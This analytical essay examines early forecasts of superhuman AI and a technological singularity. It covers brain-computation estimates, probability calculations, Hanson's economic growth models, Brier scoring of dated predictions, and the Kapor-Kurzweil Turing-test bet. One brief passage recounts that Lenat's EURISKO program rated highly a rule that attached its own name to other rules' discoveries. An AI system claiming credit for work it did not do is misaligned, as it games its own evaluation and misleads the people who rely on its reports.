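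Some readers suspected that fear had now replaced hope. In the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay about his own folly, Phil Goetz compared Yudkowsky's position to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. On this reading, destroying the universe would be so bad that even a tiny risk of it outweighs everything else. Nick Tarleton answered that Pascal's wager fails partly because it gives no reason to consider Christianity more probable than a religion that saves only unbelievers, and that the case for safe AI doesn't have this flaw. His answer holds only if there are separate reasons to think the danger is reasonably likely, since high stakes can justify precautions against an unlikely disaster but aren't evidence that it will happen.

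Another reader asked how much Yudkowsky's past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. People were still arguing about this years later. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical post, prompted a long discussion, after which its author wrote that a second version should either drop its overall claim about how far to defer to him or defend it more explicitly. Yudkowsky's record matters most when he asks people to take his word for something, and much less for an argument like the one about chess that he gave Horgan. He said that if people could improve machines only up to their own level, progress in computer chess should have slowed once the programs passed the best humans, and it did not. Anyone can check this against the ratings of chess programs. But chess is a single skill, so the example shows that human ability isn't a natural ceiling there, not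 how quickly a machine could improve its general intelligence.

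## What a numerical probability could rest on

Others can check a forecaster's probability if she shows how she calculated it, whether she is hopeful or frightened. Few people in the early debates did this. The most common calculation compared computers with the human brain. A forecaster could also multiply the chances of separate steps, combine the chances of separate routes, or extrapolate from the history of economic growth.

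### From brain cells to a date

Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that it detects edges and motion at a million points in an image, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.

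The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole of it.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with chips that Moravec rated at about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no independent measure of that efficiency, and if his estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

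Moravec's estimate of the necessary computing power had already risen a hundredfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls starting in the 1970s with 10^12, which he got by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in circuits. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He reached 10^14 when he scaled by volume instead, since neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to have the necessary power by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s he expected a $1,000 computer to have it by about 2030. Although he now wanted ten times the power for a tenth of the price, the date hardly moved, partly by luck, because the cost of computing had begun to fall faster.

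Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's figure as a lower estimate and calculated a higher one from the brain's connections. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second along each connection and 5 bits per signal:

10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17,

which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because the brain seems to use large groups of neurons to do the same job.

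The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If the brain needs *B* operations per second and computers double in speed every *T* years, the wait is

*T* × log₂(*B* / (1.5 × 10^12)).

For 10^14 this comes to about six doublings. The table gives the year in which the best supercomputer would reach each level.

| Operations per second needed | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 24 months |
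|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| 10^17 | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |
| 2 × 10^19 | 2021 | 2033 | 2045 |

Bostrom's own dates were 2004 to 2008 for the lower estimate and 2015 to 2024 for the higher one. The later range fits the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17. The bottom row uses a figure from a postscript he added in 2005, after the Blue Brain project had set out to simulate nerve cells in far more detail than he had thought necessary.

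As with Kurzweil's dates, an error of a factor of 1,000 in the brain estimate shifts the predicted date by only about ten doublings. That is ten years if speed doubles every year, fifteen if every eighteen months, and twenty if every two years.

But the method requires the trend to last. Bostrom doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or past 2012, and every date in the lower two rows is later. He also allowed up to another decade before AI researchers could use such machines. Yudkowsky, in a passage that Hanson quoted during the 1998 debate, expected computers to reach the human level in about 2035 if progress continued at the old rate.

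The table also covers only the hardware needed to run a mind, not to train one. A child takes about twenty years to become an educated adult, and a program that learned at the same speed on equally powerful hardware would take as long. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on central computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, and then copy the results. That would cut twenty years to about a week. But it would also require another ten doublings of computing power, so anyone who thinks researchers need many quick attempts should make every date in the table ten to twenty years later.

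### From the date to a probability

Bostrom expected neuroscience to supply the software. His "wild guess" was that in about fifteen years people would know enough about the brain's basic principles to imitate them. He had some evidence that there were few such principles. When researchers rerouted the nerves of newborn ferrets, the part of the brain that normally handles hearing learned to respond to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex therefore seems to be a fairly general learning device, and genes don't have to specify every circuit in it. This is a good reason to think there is less to discover than the brain's complexity suggests, but it doesn't help much with estimating the date, because even a few principles can take a long time to find.

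In the abstract of his 1998 paper, Bostrom offered "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. The paper gave no probability, and many readers must have taken it for a forecast. In a postscript of March 2008, Bostrom wrote that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, since one could also make a case against. All things considered, he assigned "less than a 50% probability" to superintelligence by 2033.

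A figure like that could come from multiplying two probabilities. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.9 to sufficient hardware by 2033, and 0.5 to the software being ready by then if the hardware is. Her probability for both is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Changing the software probability to 0.1 lowers the result to 0.09, and changing it to 0.9 raises it to 0.81. The calculation about neurons supports only the 0.9 for hardware. Nearly all the disagreement between an optimist and a skeptic can therefore be about the software, for which Bostrom had a wild guess and some evidence from ferrets.

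Bostrom tracks hardware and progress in AI separately in his postscripts. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, exceeding Moravec's estimate for the brain roughly on schedule. Bostrom added that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence. The lack of a breakthrough despite this hardware is weak evidence against the view that hardware was the only obstacle, since AI researchers did not have exclusive use of the machine and the true requirement might have been 10^17 operations per second.

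### Steps that depend on one another

Michael Nielsen's comment in the 1998 symposium suggests another way to get a number. He wrote that Vinge's conception of the Singularity requires three hypotheses:

- *Dominant AI*: the machine takeover that he thought highly questionable comes within a few decades.
- *Incomprehensibility*: if that happens, people can't make predictions beyond that point.
- *Defeatism*: new technologies will enable anything that the laws of physics allow, so it is pointless to try to make predictions.

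Nielsen gave no probabilities. If we give the hypotheses 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability of all three is

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036.

The multiplication is valid only if each number is the probability of a hypothesis *given that the earlier ones are true*. Incomprehensibility already has this form, because it begins with "if", but Defeatism doesn't. A person might give Defeatism 0.2 in general but 0.7 on the assumption that AIs dominate the world and nobody can predict what they will do, since defeatists would more likely be right in such a world. The product is then 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126, three and a half times as large. If we know only her overall 0.2 for Defeatism, her probability for the whole story could be anything from 0 to 0.18.

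Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps also makes it easy to reach a low answer. Ten steps with a probability of 0.9 each give about 0.35, and most people hesitate to put any step in a speculative argument above 0.9. A critic can therefore bring almost any forecast below one half by dividing it into enough steps. Forecasters can avoid this by estimating how likely each step is given that all the earlier ones have happened, and by being willing to answer 0.99.

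Nielsen's product of 0.036 is also conditional on his assumption that people would build machines more intelligent than themselves. Someone who gives that assumption a probability of 0.5 should cut the figure to 0.018. The 0.036 also excludes a world in which AIs dominate everything but remain partly predictable, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 with the same numbers. Most people would call that a singularity, and Vinge probably would too, since he claimed only that progress would become less understandable. Nielsen's three hypotheses can therefore be very unlikely to all hold even if the part that worries people most is likely.

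### Routes with a common obstacle

Believers tended to count the possible routes to a singularity, while skeptics counted the steps needed to reach it. John Clark, a member of the Extropians list, gave the shortest version of the believers' argument in a message that Hanson answered on 11 September 1998. He wrote that artificial intelligence was only one path to the singularity, that nanotechnology was another and quantum computers perhaps a third, and that "you only need one path to go somewhere."

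The logic is correct. If each of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence has a probability of 0.3, and they are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 0.76.

Now suppose that all four also need some shared condition, with a probability of 0.5. It might be that civilization avoids a catastrophe, or that people learn to manage extremely complicated systems. (Vinge ranked a failure to manage complexity second among his scenarios.) The probability that at least one route succeeds is then

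0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38.

This treats 0.3 as the chance of each route *once the condition holds*. If 0.3 is instead the overall chance of each route, including the risk of the shared obstacle, each must have a chance of 0.6 when the condition holds, and the total is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^4) ≈ 0.49. A forecaster who says "0.3 for each route" has to explain which she means. On either reading, the total cannot exceed 0.5, however many routes there are.

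A shared condition also changes what we should learn from failure. Suppose the AI route fails. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of the other three succeeds stays at 0.66. If they share the condition, and each has a 0.3 chance of success when it holds, the failure is some evidence that the condition doesn't hold. The condition's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.35 / 0.85 ≈ 0.41, and the chance that at least one of the other three succeeds drops from 0.33 to 0.27.

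Clark's paths are less separate than they look. Nanotechnology and quantum computers might provide enormous computing power, but somebody would still need a mind to run on it. The best candidate for a separate path is uploading, which copies an existing brain into a computer. In one of the 15 selected posts by Finney and colleagues, Vinge noted that uploading "sidesteps most people's impossibility arguments". It requires scanning a brain in sufficient detail instead of designing an intelligence.

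The number of routes is also partly arbitrary. By 1998 Vinge had added two mechanisms to his original four, networks of tiny processors and the gentle merging of humanity with its machines. Six independent routes at 0.3 each would raise the total probability from 0.76 to 0.88. But both additions overlap heavily with the networks and human-computer links already on his list, so counting them in full would overstate the total. Hanson's complaint that nobody examined any one idea for long applies to the arithmetic too, because adding a fifth route is much easier than finding out whether 0.3 is right for each of the first four.

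### The supply of capital

Hanson preferred to start from economic history. Unlike Vinge, he used "singularity" to mean a period of extremely fast economic growth, though superhuman machines might cause it.

An economy grows when people use part of their capital, meaning machines, skills and anything else that helps to make products, to create more capital. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, built a simple model of how much of it they use in this way. Let *x* be the share of capital that people devote to making more capital, divided by the fraction of the return that investors keep for themselves. With his values for 1995, the model reduces to

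total growth per year = 1.6% × *x* / (1 − *x*).

The 1.6 percent is the rate at which people discount the future (3 percent a year) minus the population growth rate (1.4 percent). Hanson put *x* at 0.68 in 1995, which gives growth of 3.4 percent. At 0.9 the economy would grow by about 14 percent a year, and at 0.99 by about 158 percent. He estimated that *x* had been 0.13 in 1750, 0.34 in 1825 and 0.50 in 1905. If *x* keeps rising at about that pace, it will approach 1 near 2150, and the growth rate will rise without limit.

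Hanson presented this date as possible but not obvious, and he was right to be careful. He calculated the values of *x* from growth rates using the model, so their steady rise isn't independent evidence that the model is correct. His growth figure for 1750 came from two countries, and he called it very crude.

The model is more useful for explaining why a single invention might not be enough. A new technology speeds up growth only if it raises the return on the *worst* project still worth funding, because investors race to start better projects as soon as they become attractive, and the race uses up the extra profit. The technology must therefore improve almost every kind of capital. In Hanson's example, making electricity almost free to generate would change the economy little at first, because consumers pay mostly for its transport. A machine that could do nearly any human job might meet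 his condition, but he wanted supporters of the idea to show this in standard economic terms.

### Two million years of growth

His other method led to a much earlier date. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised several times up to 2000), Hanson took estimates of world output over two million years and looked for the simplest set of exponential curves that would fit them, preferring a version with three curves.

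| Economy | Time for output to double | Doublings attributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 so far |

(The world economy actually doubled about every 15 years at the time. The 6.3 years is the model's estimate of the pace once industry has fully taken over.)

Farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. If a new economy outpaced industry by a similar factor, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate." If the industrial economy produced only as many doublings as hunting or farming had, its successor should have appeared by 1976 or 1996. A comparison with the growth of animal brains before humans gave a date of 2072. He concluded that the change was likely within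 the next century.

In March 2000 Hanson told the Extropians list, in a post titled *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, that he had revised his view and now basically predicted a "singularity" in the next century. This was a smaller change than it sounds, because in September 1998 he had already told Clark that he had never said the singularity wouldn't happen, only that its supporters had offered no coherent argument for it.

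The precision comes mostly from his choice of curves. He also fitted a model that adds four exponentials together, which matched the data almost as well as the one he preferred, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7 percent. But its estimates of the next doubling time ranged from 18 days to four years, and a doubling every two weeks would produce a very different world from a doubling every four years.

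Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and the actual growth was 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth. It got the final speed of the industrial economy almost exactly right, but dated the full transition to about 2060, whereas the complete data gave 2020. He inferred that the method predicts speeds better than dates. The test was fair to run and report, but he already knew the whole history when he chose the kind of model. A reader of his blog, Overcoming Bias, later asked him to declare his tests before seeing the data.

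The greatest weakness is that there have been only two transitions between economies, since the step from animal brains to hunting compares the size of a brain with the size of an economy. Farming halved the doubling time 7.9 times, and industry halved it another 7.2 times. If the number of halvings at each transition follows a normal distribution, these two observations give a standard 90 percent range of about 3.7 to 11.4 halvings for the next one. The new doubling time would then lie anywhere between six months and less than a day.

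Even this range assumes that there will be a next transition. The record can't show how often economies fail to make one, because we have only one world economy. *A note on historical economic growth*, on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if the modes follow a regular pattern, but sees no very strong reason to think that they do. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that commissioned research on the question, makes the weaker and more defensible claim that 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another increase, because growth has sped up greatly over history. That is enough to reject a probability of zero, but not to choose between 0.05 and 0.5.

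The early data are poor as well. Hanson took most of his series from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long 1998), which multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person. De Long found that the authorities on population mostly agreed, except around 5000 BC, where one gave a figure about eight times as high as the rest. That is almost exactly when Hanson's model switches from hunting to farming. A factor of eight is three doublings, and the model has fewer than nine doublings in the whole hunting era.

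Better statistics have not removed the difficulty. The economist David Roodman (2020) built a model of continuously accelerating growth that allows for random shocks. It fits most of the last 12,000 years well, but it makes both the surge of the nineteenth century and the steady growth of recent decades look unlikely. A commenter on the essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* who had published a model of this kind admitted that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than verbal debate.

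Hanson became more modest in some ways but still gave specific numbers. By December 2000 his abstract said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. In his 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that if the pattern held, growth would speed up between 60-fold and 250-fold (quoted in Econlib, 2008), and the economy would double in a week to a month. He conceded in the same article that a social theory like his is less testable than one in the physical sciences.

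### Five percent for EURISKO

Looking back, Yudkowsky gave EURISKO a 5 percent chance of a singularity without using any of these methods. Douglas Lenat developed the program around 1980. It could apply its rules of thumb to one another, so in principle it could improve its own methods of improvement. It designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament two years in a row. It also had a rule that was rated highly because it attached its own name to other rules' discoveries.

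No singularity followed, but that hardly counts against Yudkowsky, since he gave that outcome a probability of 0.95. A skeptic who put the chance of a singularity at one in a million would have given the same outcome a probability of almost 1. Someone who initially trusted both equally should now favor the skeptic only slightly, with a probability of about 0.51.

Forecasters usually deal with this problem by collecting many predictions. If a weather service gives a 5 percent chance of rain on a thousand days and it rains on about fifty of them, its forecasts were accurate. Testing Yudkowsky's figure this way would require a list of programs that he would have given a 5 percent chance of success, but he named only one. If his figure was right and the cases were independent, the probability that twenty such programs would all fail is 0.36, and it would take 59 failures to bring that probability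 below 0.05. The list would also end at the first success, after which there might be nobody left who cared whether the figure was accurate.

Betting doesn't help much either. A person who gives an event a 5 percent chance should accept a bet on it at slightly better than 19 to 1, and refusing would suggest that she doesn't mean the figure. But a bet that pays out only after a singularity isn't worth much if money has lost its use by then. Yudkowsky also gave his figure well after the program had stalled, when nobody could have bet against it, so it can only be a claim about what was reasonable to believe beforehand.

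That claim can be debated, because people can study how EURISKO worked. If its rules could discover only small variations on what Lenat had put in, then a well-informed observer should have said much less than 5 percent before the program ran. If each round of discoveries made the next round larger for a while, 5 percent looks more sensible. Yudkowsky could have made his number checkable by saying how many rounds of improvement he would expect from a program about to run away, and how many from one about to stall.

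## How the early forecasts have fared

Nobody can check Yudkowsky's 5 percent for EURISKO, but most of the early forecasters named a date, and several of the dates have passed.

| Claim | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | 2000 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky: "Singularity 2005" | 2005 | Missed, but it was a target |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence within thirty years | 2023 | Failed on most readings |
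| Kurzweil: a brain's computing power for $1,000 | about 2023 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: a machine passes the Turing test | end of 2029 | Open |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | end of 2030 | Open |
| Bostrom: superintelligence, at less than 50 percent | 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Good's forecast failed outright. By the end of 2000, a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but no machine could match an ordinary adult across the full range of intellectual tasks, let alone surpass the cleverest. Yudkowsky's date of 2005 also passed, but it was not a forecast.

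The date of Kurzweil's hardware forecast has also passed. He estimated that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in October 2022 for about $1,600, performs roughly 8 × 10^13 calculations per second in ordinary single precision. That is 5 × 10^13 per $1,000, which is short of his estimate by a factor of about 400. With the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs often use, the shortfall is closer to a factor of fifty. Starting from Kurzweil's own figure for 2000, speed per dollar doubled about every nineteen months, not every year. The miss matters less than it seems, because AI companies can use machines that cost more than $1,000.

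### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster who gave a failed event a probability of 0.55 was less wrong than one who gave it 0.99. The Brier score measures how much less. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its simplest form it is the squared gap between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

score = (*f* − *o*)².

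A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. Good's "more probable than not" therefore scored above 0.25. His score was 0.26 if he meant 0.51 and 0.90 if he meant 0.95.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster's real credence in an event is 0.7. If the penalty were the plain gap, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for announcing 0.7 and only 0.30 for announcing 1, so she would do better to exaggerate. With the squared gap, her expected penalty is 0.21 for announcing 0.7 and 0.30 for announcing 1.

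Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If that means he was 90 percent confident in the window, his Brier score will be 0.01 if it arrives by 2030 and 0.81 if it doesn't. Neither score would show whether he was well calibrated, meaning that things he gives a probability of 0.9 happen about 90 percent of the time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 0.9 will still score 0.81 one time in ten, and someone who says 0.9 about everything will sometimes score 0.01.

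Vinge made only one forecast of this kind, and even ten would be too few to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. A calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent events a 90 percent chance each has about a 7 percent chance of being right seven times or fewer. An overconfident forecaster who gives the same probabilities, but whose events happen 70 percent of the time, has a 38 percent chance of being right at least eight times.

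A single outcome can still favor one forecaster over another. Suppose Vinge gives a probability of 0.9 that the event happens by the end of 2030, a skeptic gives 0.2, and we initially trust them equally. If the event happens by then, our credence that Vinge had the better figure should rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. If it doesn't, our credence should fall to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.11.

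### Vinge's window

Vinge made more than one dated claim in 1993, though people usually quote only the window. He also wrote that he believed the creation of superhuman intelligence would occur "during the next thirty years", a period that ended in March 2023. The chatbots of that spring wrote fluent essays and passed some professional exams, but they also made elementary mistakes, and hardly anyone considered them superhuman minds. If "I believe" meant a probability of 0.7, the claim gets a Brier score of 0.49. The abstract makes a weaker claim, that people would have "the technological means" within thirty years, which is harder to score because the means might exist for years before anyone used them properly.

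The reprint titled *Technological singularity* includes Vinge's notes from 2003, in which he wrote that his range of 2005 to 2030 was still "reasonable". That range had not yet begun, so he had no failed forecast to explain. He also thought his 1993 essay had missed the strongest argument against a singularity, the failure to manage complex software. He had already ranked this failure second among his scenarios in 1998, and it didn't lead him to change the dates.

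In the notes, Vinge also repeated the two signs he had proposed in 1998, the fate of large software projects and the success of biological methods. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, very loosely modeled on the brain, and their developers train them on examples instead of writing rules for their behavior. By Vinge's standard, this success of biological methods is evidence against the pessimistic scenario and for a singularity, but it does not show that one will arrive by 2030.

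The notes also make the window harder to score because Vinge now allowed that a soft takeoff could take decades, "perhaps more than a century". The year of a hard takeoff would be clear, but if a soft one began in 2025 and ended in 2110, people could date it to almost any year in between. Vinge's wording favors the creation of the first greater-than-human intelligence as the date, but in a gradual change that moment might be impossible to identify.

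The passing of time should have lowered his confidence a little each year. Suppose he had spread his 0.9 evenly over the 26 years of the window and kept 0.1 for a later arrival or none. If nothing has happened by the end of 2026, four years remain, which originally held 0.9 × 4/26 ≈ 0.14. The probability that the event still comes in time is now

0.14 / (0.14 + 0.1) ≈ 0.58.

This accounts only for the time that has passed. Someone who has watched AI improve quickly may reasonably assign a higher probability, and anyone who thought the later years of the window were likelier should have given them more than 0.14 at the start.

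### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil has kept the same two dates, 2029 and 2045, for over twenty years. He told Science Friday in 2024 that a machine would "probably" pass the Turing test before 2029, but that he saw no reason to change the forecast and was also sticking with 2045. His book of that year, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*. On 24 September 2026, itmania.hu's Hungarian news item *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still held to 2029, and to a merger of human and artificial intelligence by 2045.

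Kurzweil has changed what he expects in those years more than he has changed the years themselves. In 2005 he treated passing the Turing test as the sign of human-level intelligence. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of a podcast interview, he now thinks the test only shows that a machine matches an ordinary person. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), he requires expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine ideas from all of them. This makes his 2029 forecast harder to meet, but having two standards also gives his admirers two chances to claim success. Only the 2005 version is old enough to count as an early forecast.

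His forecast of the Singularity itself is much vaguer. In 2005 he tied the event to machines with a billion times the capacity of all living people. Mediafax quotes him as expecting intelligence to grow a millionfold by 2045, while the podcast summary gives the figure as a thousandfold. At one doubling a year, those two increases are ten years apart, so both can't fall in 2045 on the same curve. The summary may be wrong, but if a factor of a thousand doesn't change the date, it's hard to see what the date depends on.

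Kurzweil made a smaller prediction in the same podcast that is easier to check. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying that 2026 would bring many things that "remind us of AGI" without convincing people. That fairly described the debate over AGI by the autumn of 2026.

If Kurzweil's 2029 forecast turns out right, he will deserve more credit for the date than for the reasoning. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarizes his plan for the software, which depended on ever better brain scans. Developers instead trained the chatbots that now imitate people mostly on text. Kurzweil did expect machines to acquire knowledge by reading, but with an intelligence copied largely from the brain.

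### The wager with Kapor

The 2029 forecast is the only one of the period with a proper procedure for deciding it. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor bet that none will. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if he wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

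Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules. A trial goes as follows:

1. Three human judges exchange text messages with four candidates, one computer and three people. Each judge spends two hours with each candidate, which makes 24 hours of interviews.
2. All four candidates try to seem human, and all of them may lie about their lives.
3. Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).
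4. The computer passes if at least two judges take it for a human *and* its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

The people must have no help from machine intelligence, whether implanted or external. A committee of three chooses the judges and settles the details. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their stand-ins, each hold a seat, and the third member is supposed to represent a middle position. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029.

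The rules require at least three trials per session but don't specify how many the computer must pass, which could matter a great deal. If the computer has a 0.2 chance of passing any one trial, its chance of passing at least one out of three is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49, and its chance of passing all three is 0.008. The committee will have to choose how many passes to require, and two of its members have a stake in that choice.

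Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, granted that a machine might get a perfect score on a college entrance test or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since these depend on recalling facts. He thought conversation was different because a shrewd judge would ask about having a body, senses and feelings. Kurzweil hoped machines would learn by reading, but Kapor argued that most of what people know about physical and emotional life is tacit and never written down, so a machine can't find it in a library. He added that AI had a record of excessive promises. The expert systems of the 1980s, for example, were supposed to rival human specialists but coped only with narrow sets of facts.

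In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil agreed that most experience is not book learning, but answered that AIs would deal with people directly and could watch an enormous amount of human interaction over the web. He also admitted that a machine would have to defend an invented life story, which is harder than defending a real one, even for a human.

In 2014 the organizers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot had passed Turing's test, and people wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning, but he didn't accept the victory. The evidence is now much better. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes an experiment in which Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen had nearly 500 people each chat with a human and a program at the same time and then pick the human. People picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when the researchers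 told it to play a particular character, and 36 percent of the time without those instructions. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

These results count heavily against Kapor's reasons. Bergen said that the programs won by being casual, funny and fallible, not by showing knowledge. Kapor had expected a machine without a body or feelings to give itself away in just those respects. Evidently, much tacit knowledge does leave traces in text.

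The results don't settle the wager, though. The conversations lasted five minutes, or fifteen in a second version, while the wager's rules call for two hours. The interrogators were students and paid volunteers, but the committee can choose people who are good at unmasking machines. If a program were indistinguishable from a person, interrogators would pick it as the human half the time, not 73 percent. An interrogator who noticed what made GPT-4.5 so appealing, and always chose the other candidate, would have been right 73 percent of the time. A judge with two hours and some practice might learn to do that.

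Turing's own forecast has done better than the wager, apart from its date. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, give it as a pass rate of 30 percent by the year 2000. GPT-4.5 exceeded that rate about a quarter of a century late, even without being given a persona. ELIZA came within seven points of it, so 30 percent was never a very demanding standard.

Kurzweil's wager was still open in late 2026. Barnett (2020) posted a question about it on the forecasting site Metaculus, titled *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. By October 2025, 525 forecasters had answered, and they gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning.

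### Predictions always twenty years away

For the Singularity Institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala used the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong turned each into a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Under that rule, Vinge's window becomes 2017, 24 years after he wrote.

Before examining the predictions, they expected them to be poor. Experts judge well when they do the same task repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, as chess players do, but someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive may wait thirty years to find out. Many forecasters also reasoned from hardware alone, which is valid only if AI needs more work but no new ideas.

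Gaps of fifty years between predicted dates were common. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that their latest predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones. The data did not support the common joke that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it.

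The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to rest on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction *relied on* expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. Armstrong then recounted the predictions by group:

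| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although the numbers are small. The difference doesn't show that anyone was more accurate. People who believe general AI is near are more likely to work on it, so their optimism may have led to their expertise rather than resulted from it.

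The argument from failed predictions also has a flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Predictions with short horizons are more likely to have failed already. If, in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person had predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty, and AI had not arrived by the end of 2010, then three of the ten-year predictions would have failed, two of the twenty-year ones and only one of the thirty-year ones. The failed predictions would have shorter horizons on average than the full set. If the failed predictions nevertheless resemble the whole set, then the newer predictions must differ from the older ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

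A more direct comparison is less favorable to the forecasters. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the list, with duplicates removed and 65 predictions left. Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future. The six made before 1980 all predicted a shorter wait than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time. Public statements also tended to give dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did. People with an exciting date are presumably more likely to announce it, and this applies to nearly everyone in the early singularity debates.

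A sensible person could keep saying that AI is about twenty years away, even though the repetition looks damning. If the chance of human-level AI is 3.4 percent in every year that it hasn't yet arrived, the median wait is twenty years, and it is still twenty years after a decade without success. The pattern is suspicious only if the forecaster claims to be reading a trend, because a trend should bring the date closer. Kurzweil's date has come closer. In 2005 he predicted the singularity for 2045, which was forty years away then and is nineteen years away now.

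### The question in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, some people thought that human-level AI had already arrived. A comment in *Nature*, quoted in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, interpreted Turing's question as whether machines could show the flexible, general competence of human thought, and said the answer "looks like 'yes'". It cited the 73 percent result for GPT-4.5. That result, which came from five-minute chats, is weak support for so broad a claim, since Bergen himself said the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is.

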